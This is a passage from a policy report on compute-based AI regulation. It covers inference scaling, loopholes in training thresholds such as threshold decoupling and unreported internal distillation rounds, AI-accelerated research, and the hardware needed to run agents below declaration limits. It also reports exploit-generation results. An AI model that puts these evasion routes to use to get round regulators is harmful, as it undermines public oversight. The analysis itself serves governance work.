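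Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average, though this sample had only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, using more than 600 times as many tokens added 0.3 points. Scores on two software benchmarks also rose very little, but there the researchers less than doubled budgets that were already large.

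Feedback made a big difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. This feedback isn't available when someone asks a question whose answer nobody knows.

Cyberattacks are among the tasks where extra inference helps most, since an agent can try an exploit and see whether it works. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The gains did not plateau, and the operator needed no special skill. Each doubling of tokens added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so on hard tasks even a modest improvement can require a much larger budget.

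AISI also measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models on its narrower cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a regulator who tested only up to 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

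McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from large inference budgets than older ones. Newer models solved harder problems and solved them more reliably, while the two oldest models stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath. Ord's rule adds the same amount for every model, so it probably overstates what older ones can gain. We can't use these tests to calculate a better exchange rate between inference and training compute, because newer models also differ in their training methods and developers rarely disclose the training compute.

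*AnalogLayoutWorld* (November 2026) reported an example from circuit design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using about 11 million tokens per task. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 used three times as many tokens and scored 0.48.

But a weaker model can be dangerous without matching the best one. If a task requires a fixed level of ability, extra inference may be enough for the weaker model to reach it, even as the gap between it and stronger models widens.

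A plateau in one long run also does not always mark the limit. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. They compared the agents' progress with what independent attempts would achieve. If one person makes ten times as many attempts as another, the best attempt has a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, of coming from the larger batch. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, those odds correspond to a 400-point lead, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

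Several agents beat that rate early on, when they could learn from their own previous attempts. All of them eventually fell below it, though they kept improving, and starting again then became the better choice. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three separate sessions beat a single long session by 264 points. Splitting works because software scores every solution, so picking the best one takes almost no work.

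Better post-training also changes how much inference is needed to replace a given amount of training compute, so a conversion factor written into law would soon be out of date. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, and by December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Reinforcement learning has also let models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

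### Changing the thresholds

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a loophole called "threshold decoupling". A developer keeps training compute below the legal threshold, then uses long inference to match the best models without facing the stricter rules. The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

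That example shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading one, but inference may not be the reason. o1 also reasons at length, so DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example in *Position*. A 4-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers applied a new inference-scaling technique.

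Ansari suggests that heavy inference could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise require training with 10^26. At the rates from Ord's rule and the GPQA token counts, this would take roughly 200 to 700 times as much inference. That is plausible for a handful of tasks with checkable answers, if the model's performance doesn't plateau first.

One response is to count inference compute toward the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include it. But Ord points out that existing thresholds identify dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. The same model could then be below the threshold in one use and above it in another.

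Ord suggests adding a lower training threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. The ordinary threshold could stay at 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models were still new when Ord first proposed this, but developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to most capable models and the higher one would matter much less. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by releasing a model without such training and leaving others to add it.

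Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU could classify models this way under its existing law, but that California could not under SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget users can select and run safety tests at that budget. An open-weight model has no such maximum, and Caparelli Piochi proposes only that the developer disclose the information in the model's documentation. Goemans and colleagues describe a test that fits open-weight models better, which is to ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

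A regime that relies on a training limit could also lower the limit to leave a margin for extra inference. Suppose a regulator wants no model to exceed the abilities of one trained with 10^25 FLOP at ordinary settings, and expects some users to apply 100 times as much inference. Under Ord's rule, the extra inference is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the limit would have to be about 4×10^23 FLOP. Using the rate from the GPQA token counts, the limit would be about 2×10^23 FLOP. Both are below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla does not specify how large such a margin should be.

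## Can existing models be used to build stronger ones?

Developers already use existing models to write and select training data, to produce practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and to carry out parts of AI research. All of this uses inference compute to build better models, and a limit on training compute may count only a fraction of that compute.

### Making and filtering training data

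A developer who runs short of good training text can have an existing model write more. The developer uses a large amount of inference compute to have the model produce many proofs or computer programs, checks them with software, and adds the best ones to the next model's training data. Ord suggests that something similar could work for essays, which would be edited over several rounds and kept only if judged good enough. A model can also read human-written documents and discard the poor ones.

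The shortage is mainly of high-quality text. According to Ord, the web holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but court documents show that Meta trained on a pirated library of books because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without them.

Keeping only a small share of model-generated training data takes a lot of compute. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating the token with a model of the same size (6N FLOP against 2N, where N is the number of parameters). A developer who keeps one token in three therefore uses about as much compute to generate the data as to train on it. If the developer keeps one token in 100, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as training.

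### Practice attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting each task many times. Each attempt, or rollout, is ordinary inference. Rollouts account for a quarter of the compute (2N out of 8N) if the developer trains on every token, and more if it discards some attempts.

Companies rarely disclose how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The clearest public figure is from July 2025 and is second-hand. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4, which Ord puts at roughly 10^26 FLOP. That would have doubled the total, whereas fine-tuning had added at most 14% in the cases that Heim and Koessler knew of a year earlier. Ord thinks xAI got little improvement from that compute, perhaps because reinforcement learning is inefficient.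 A model can work through a long attempt and learn only whether it succeeded. Developers have had more than a year since then to improve their methods, so the share in current models could be quite different.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Developers can also repeat the process, using each new model to make training data for the next. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means getting better results from a model by giving it more inference compute, and distillation means training a new model to match those results without the extra compute.

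The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Ord describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The developers start with a neural network, M0, that looks at a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Its parameters are random, so its first estimates are worthless.
2. Two copies of M0 play 25,000 games against each other with the help of search. Before each move, software explores possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times to decide which ones to follow and how good the resulting positions are. The network plays better with search than alone.
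3. The developers train the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the actual winners of the games. The result, M1, can find in one step some of the moves that M0 found only by searching.
4. They repeat the process with M1. Its better estimates improve the search, which then provides better examples for training M2.

The process can start from random parameters because the rules of Go determine who won each game. Even badly played games therefore give the network some correct information.

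After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. By then its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

Without any search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had stored a great deal of skill in the parameters, but search added more than 2,100 points. Ord explains in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that progress stopped when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the result of the search.

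Extra inference can get better answers from a finished model, but it has to be repeated for every task, whereas a developer who distills the improvement into a model only has to run the extra inference once. If the developer then publishes that model, everyone who downloads it gets the improvement without the extra inference.

### What carries over to language models

For a language model, amplification would mean long reasoning or many attempts, and distillation would mean training a new model to give the final answer directly. One round seems feasible, and Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. It is less clear whether developers can repeat the process many times. The gains might stop early, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company make the full cycle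 work for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

Most tasks for language models also lack an exact test of success like the rules that decide who won a game of Go. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so repeated rounds of training might produce superhuman ability in those fields and much less elsewhere. When a person or another model has to judge the answers, training reinforces any wrong answers the judge approves, and the next round starts with a model that has learned those mistakes.

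Even experts are not very consistent judges. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Although Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimates that human researchers match the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Smaller models trained on more data

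In the second half of the study for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that companies are preparing for this kind of cycle. Small models need less compute to generate data, so the study compares the size of published models with the size that scaling laws recommend for the same training compute. Relative to that recommendation, model size has been multiplied by about 0.58 each year, which halves it roughly every 15 months. Developers have made up the difference by training on more tokens.

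At that rate, a model trained with a given amount of compute would have about a fifth as many parameters after three years and use a fifth as much compute per token. The trend can't continue forever. Ruiloba Portilla cites one estimate that the smallest workable size is about 30% of the recommended size. Models that start at the recommended size would reach that limit in a little over two years. In another study, models were trained far past that point, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without losing accuracy. A third study found that models below a certain size never learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on.

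Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence "circumstantial" because it shows only that the conditions for the cycle are in place. Smaller models and falling inference prices make it cheaper to produce training data, but a company would make the same choices just to serve its customers more cheaply. Public data on model sizes and prices can't show what companies do with their models' outputs.

### What a training limit counts

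Suppose someone has the 32-billion-parameter model write 500 billion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains the model further on those 50 billion. The total depends on what the regulator counts:

| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only the further training | 9.6×10^21 |
| The further training and the writing of the data | 4.2×10^22 |
| Both of these and the model's original training | 2.9×10^24 |

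Read literally, MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the compute in the first row, which is just below the draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP. If the writing counted too, the total would be four times the reporting level. Aguirre's rule, which counts every computation behind an output, would give the figure in the last row.

Writing the data is also easier to spread across separate machines than the further training is. A single exempt cluster of 16 H100s, running at a tenth of full speed, would take about eight months to write the data. The same cluster would take about two weeks to do the further training at half speed.

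Rollouts are harder to exclude because they are a step in training. Ord reads the EU's AI Act as counting inference used during training towards its threshold. But he notes that the law requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model through many internal rounds without regulators or the public knowing about it.

A separate limit on post-training is useful because a cap on total compute could not distinguish a small update from a large one for the many existing models that have already used more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's post-training limit would apply to the distillation step. If each round used a billion tokens, it would take only about 1.9×10^20 FLOP, and the 32-billion-parameter model could go through about 520 rounds before reaching the limit. Regulators would therefore have to add the rounds together.

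The limit is also looser for smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter model could train on eight times as many tokens with the same FLOP, so the trend towards smaller models lets developers train on more data within the limit. The limit also wouldn't stop anyone from using a model to look for better training methods.

### How well models do AI research

Research involves deciding which experiments to run as well as writing the code for them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the first skill separately in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least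 two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, while the quality of the final results had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

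Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' solutions, so the result may reflect the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than a limitation of AI.

Attempts at these problems could be scored unusually quickly and reliably. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, but it is what one would expect if the models depend on answers they can check.

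### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

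The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of it. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*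 adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

Both accounts could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of the work while the overall pace stays the same. The lab may also have changed its methods between the two statements, or its chief may have been more generous in an interview than its safety team was in a formal report.

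In response to the Anthropic figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

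Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, so this forecast does not independently confirm the acceleration. They also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. If the pace at Anthropic rose by a factor of only 1.4, and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI contributed a factor of about 1.3, not 1.7. There is good evidence that models can do useful research, but how much they speed up a whole company is much less certain.

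### Why research still needs experiments

By the estimate given earlier, better training methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 16 over three years. If AI sped this up by a factor of 1.7, the three-year multiplier would be about 110. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then take about 9×10^23 FLOP, just below the level at which MIRI would ban training. This assumes that the 1.7 figure, which is for overall progress at Anthropic, also applies to training methods and stays constant for three years.

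It also assumes that researchers can keep running experiments. A model can propose a thousand changes to a training method, but someone usually has to train models to find out which changes help. More reasoning can replace some of these experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it would otherwise have been idle, it became 1.38 times as efficient with its experiments, and the total cost rose by 53%. However, the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes no improvement.

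A model that could predict the results of experiments would need to run fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments and found that models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe a model by Cunningham and other economists in which the process sustains itself only if effective research effort rises by about 15% for each point that AI gains on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The economists estimated that the actual rise is about 9%. With the gains from better-chosen experiments added, a fully automated lab would exceed the requirement under most of their assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the lab would exceed it under only some of those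 assumptions, and under none if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

A training limit restricts these experiments only when they are large. The full 40-hour budget in the TasteVal tests is at most 1.4×10^20 FLOP, about a seventieth of MIRI's reporting level. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s could complete almost ten projects of that size a day, and MIRI would have to rely on its separate ban on research to stop these projects. The limit would still prevent researchers from testing a promising method in a very large training run, which matters because improvements found in small models don't always work in big ones.

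## What hardware does it take to run a capable agent?

A gaming card that costs about $2,500 can run an agent that completes many ordinary programming tasks. The best open-weight models need a server with eight or more data-centre chips, and one such server can run dozens of agents. The hardware needed for any fixed level of ability shrinks quickly, but estimates of the rate differ widely.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

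A chip needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples fills 64 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the largest gaming card has 32 GB.

The chip also has to hold the agent's working context, which is the text the model has read and written so far. To avoid processing the whole history again for every new token, the software stores some intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token. The space this takes depends on the model's design:

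- bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, it needs about 262,000 bytes of memory per token, or 34 GB for a history of 128,000 tokens. Some newer models need far less. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026 for running agents on personal computers, has two key-value heads, and three-quarters of its layers use only the last 2,048 tokens. According to the newsletter digdeeptech, its 128,000-token context takes about 1.8 GB.

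Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, limits how fast a model can write. The chip must read every parameter in use for each new token, so the bandwidth divided by the size of the parameters gives a ceiling on tokens per second. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports how fast Muse Glimmer ran on several machines, and the results follow this ceiling closely:

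| Device | Bits per parameter | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip | 16 | 8,000 | 143 | 92 |
| RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card | 16 | 1,792 | 32 | 26 |
| RTX 5090, a gaming card | 4 | 1,792 | 100 | 64 |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 4 | 273 | 15 | 12 |

Arithmetic speed hardly matters for a single agent. Muse Glimmer's language component has 28 billion parameters, so generating 64 tokens per second takes about 3.6×10^12 FLOP/s, less than 2% of what an RTX 5090 can do at 16-bit precision. The card's spare capacity can be used to run several agents at once, because the card can apply each parameter it reads to all of them. When LMSYS generated eight texts at once on the card, the total speed was 501 tokens per second, and each text was only about 2% slower than one generated alone.

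An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With 16-bit parameters, each byte is used for one operation per agent, so arithmetic would limit speed only with around 300 agents running at once. Long contexts usually fill the memory well before that. Arithmetic does limit how fast a model processes input, since the chip can handle all the tokens of a document in parallel.

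### Reduced precision and mixture-of-experts models

Rounding the parameters to fewer bits (quantisation) reduces the memory they take up and the time needed to read them. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, or about 18 GB with the scaling factors that each small group of parameters shares.

Rounding can make a model less accurate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and still reproduced its developer's scores on two benchmarks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Four bits is a much coarser format, and errors too rare to notice on short questions could matter in a task with hundreds of steps.

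Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes and how much data must be read from memory, but the memory has to hold all 744 billion parameters because the next token may need different experts.

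The memory that holds a model's weights doesn't have to be on an AI chip. Stored at 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 420 GB, of which the computer reads about 22 GB for each token it generates. A workstation with 512 GB of ordinary memory and a bandwidth of 500 GB/s could in principle generate about 20 tokens per second, though it would be very slow to process long documents.

### A small agent on a gaming card

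Suppose that in the million-token task from the earlier examples, the agent reads 900,000 tokens, such as files and error messages, and writes 100,000. The 32-billion-parameter model runs at 4 bits on an RTX 5090, taking up 18 of the card's 32 GB. Muse Glimmer's 4-bit version is the same size, so its measured speeds are a fair guide to this model's.

- Reading takes 900,000 × 6.4×10^10 ≈ 5.8×10^16 FLOP, or about 9 minutes at half the card's 16-bit speed of 209 trillion FLOP/s.
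- Writing at 64 tokens per second takes about 26 minutes.

The task therefore takes about 35 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for web pages or software tests. A PC drawing 800 watts would use about 9 cents of electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the price of a $2,500 card over three years of constant use adds about 6 cents, for a total of roughly 15 cents.

Speculative decoding makes this faster. A much smaller model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. This raised Muse Glimmer's speed on the card from 64 to 236 tokens per second, which would cut the whole task to about 16 minutes. The small model takes another 5 GB of memory.

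### A leading open-weight model on one server

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, reports that the model scored highest among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, and that it takes about 1.56 TB of memory in its native 4-bit format. AMD has fitted the parameters onto eight of its MI355X chips, although Thunder Compute says the model requires several servers. Those eight chips have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, the same as eight of Nvidia's B300s, which leaves roughly 700 GB for context.

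The model reads about 58 GB of parameters for each token, and eight B300s have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, so the maximum speed is about 1,100 tokens per second. Actual speeds are far lower because the chips must exchange results at each of the model's 93 layers. In tests with the serving program vLLM on Nvidia's closely related GB300 chips, one user got 118 tokens per second, or 370 with speculative decoding.

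At 118 tokens per second, writing the 100,000 tokens takes 14 minutes. Reading the other 900,000 takes less than half a minute, so the whole task takes about 15 minutes. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, one agent with the server to itself would cost about $10 per task. Thunder Compute gives Moonshot's own price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, or $4.20 for the same task. A provider can charge less because many customers share its chips. A real agent's bill would be higher than $4.20, since providers also charge a reduced rate each time the agent sends its history again.

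Serving many customers efficiently takes much more hardware. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use.

### How many agents 16 H100-equivalents could run

Under MIRI's draft agreement, owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. Someone with 16 H100s could run a copy of the 32-billion-parameter model on each chip at 4 bits. If the model stores its context as compactly as Muse Glimmer does, each chip has room for about 30 agents with full 128,000-token histories, or about 480 in total.

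For each round of tokens, an H100 would read 18 GB of parameters and 54 GB of context. At 3,350 GB/s, and with the efficiency LMSYS measured on the gaming card, each agent would write about 30 tokens per second. An agent would finish a million-token task in just under two hours, including the time it spends reading, and the cluster would finish about 6,000 tasks a day. With a context store like Qwen3-32B's, each chip could hold only one agent with a full history, so the cluster could run only 16 agents.

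Gaming cards give a similar result. An RTX 5090 counts as about 0.42 H100-equivalents under MIRI's formula, so 37 of them stay below MIRI's limit. Each has room for about six agents, for a total of around 220. Osman, who runs a company that sells local AI systems, reports running about 15 agents with a 27-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 3090s, a card released in 2020. About 110 RTX 3090s would fit under the limit, enough for around 200 agents at that rate. Osman doesn't state the precision or context length.

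For the large models, memory matters more than the arithmetic speed that MIRI counts. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, at 141 GB. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight H200s and leaves about 380 GB free. If each agent's context took 10 GB, two such servers, with exactly 16 H100-equivalents, could run about 75 agents at once.

Kimi K3 can also run on hardware under the limit. Sixteen H200s have about 2.26 TB of memory in total, enough for the whole model. Thunder Compute notes that H200s can load Kimi K3 but must convert its 4-bit numbers while running it, which slows them down. A server with eight B300s would have to be declared, because it counts as at least 18 H100-equivalents.

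### How well small models work as agents

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares published scores for three models that fit on a gaming card at 4 bits per weight. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has an agent complete tasks through a command line, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 61%, Muse Glimmer 52% and Google's Gemma 4 31B 43%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, the best of the three reached 51%. On simulated customer service for a bank, none scored above 24%.

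These models are clearly useful for programming but fail often enough that someone would usually have to check their work. An operator could still get a lot from them on tasks where software can test each result, because a failed attempt costs only 15 cents. The scores come from the developers and don't show how much accuracy the models lose at 4 bits.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, may make small models look better than they are. Qwen3.6-27B's published score is 77%, while CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2, which has 27 times as many parameters. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The test is also public, and developers have been practising on it for years.

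### How far small and open-weight models trail the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used four general measures of ability, none of which tested long agent tasks. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 from South Korea's LG scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the lag in practical use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

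The pattern seems to have continued on that test. Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has a published score of 86%, about the same as GPT-5's score eight months earlier.

Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025, on its general index of ability, and at four months in May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

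The gap is wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. Around mid-2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Part of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found a large gap. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating whole programs into another programming language.

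CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For cyberattacks, AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at 4 to 7 months. The model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October that GLM-5.3 lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber ability.

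All these figures measure how long ago a closed model first did what an open one can do now, so they can't show how soon open models will match today's best closed models. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought an improvement in cyber ability that AISI describes as among the largest it has seen. Open models may take longer than usual to match it.

Osman predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. The forecast fits the densing law, an empirical pattern in which the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion parameters to 28 billion takes 4.7 halvings, or about 17 months. But the law is based on short tests of models before post-training, so it may not hold for agents. And since GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from December 2025, Osman's date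 implies a lag of about two years between the frontier and a gaming card, at least twice the lag Epoch AI found.

### Why estimates of falling prices differ

The price of a fixed level of ability is another measure of how quickly hardware requirements fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that it typically fell by a factor of about 50 a year, with a range of roughly 10 to 1,000.

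Much of the difference comes from what each study priced. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score, while Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens a model used on the whole benchmark. Reasoning models often have cheap tokens but use many more of them. If the price per token falls 50-fold but a model uses eight times as many tokens to get the same score, the cost of reaching that score falls only about sixfold.

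The studies also cover different periods. Epoch AI's data include the first years of commercial language models, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, while Gundlach and colleagues' data start in April 2024 and include many more models for each benchmark. Prices also fell at different rates for different levels of ability. In the newer study, the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

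Even the lower overall estimate exaggerates how fast hardware needs are falling, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or providers accept smaller profits. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues studied only open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, and divided out the fall in chip prices. The remaining decline, from better algorithms, was a factor of about 3 a year. This is the most relevant figure for someone who already owns a fixed set of chips.

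The evidence is weakest for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests them, the study had 21 prices from 19 models, and the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

### How efficiency affects small and large owners

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of this progress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including those with the most compute, can do more with what they already have. The paper is about training, but the same reasoning applies to running models.

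Suppose better algorithms let every chip run three times as many equally capable agents. The owner of one gaming card could run 18 agents instead of 6. A company with 100,000 H100s, each running 30 agents before the improvement, could run 9 million instead of 3 million. The company would still have 500,000 times as many agents. It could also use the gain to run a better model that is too large to fit on the gaming card.

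Open-weight developers have used their efficiency gains to build larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has a trillion parameters and runs on eight H100s at 4 bits, according to the cloud company GMI Cloud. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes its November successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the largest open model in the world. Running the best downloadable model therefore takes more hardware than it did in the spring, even though running an agent as good as last year's takes less.

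Pilz, Heim and Brown expect developers with large amounts of compute to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before those abilities spread. They recommend that these developers test their models and share what they find, and that governments use the time to build defences or, for the most dangerous abilities, try to slow their spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that this period is less than a year for anything a gaming card can run. For long agent tasks it is probably longer, given the results on private benchmarks and the size of the models that do best.

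Whether the large owners' lead protects anyone depends on the threat. A defender with a stronger model may find a software flaw before an attacker does, but fixing it on everyone's computer takes time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. At Kimi K3's prices, $1,000 would pay for about 240 of the million-token tasks.

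## How much usable hardware lies outside large data centres?

Companies have bought about 40 million H100-equivalents of AI chips for data centres, and five American firms own around 70% of them. Gaming cards may add another 6 to 33 million, though most have too little memory to run a useful agent. The table gives rough estimates for autumn 2026.

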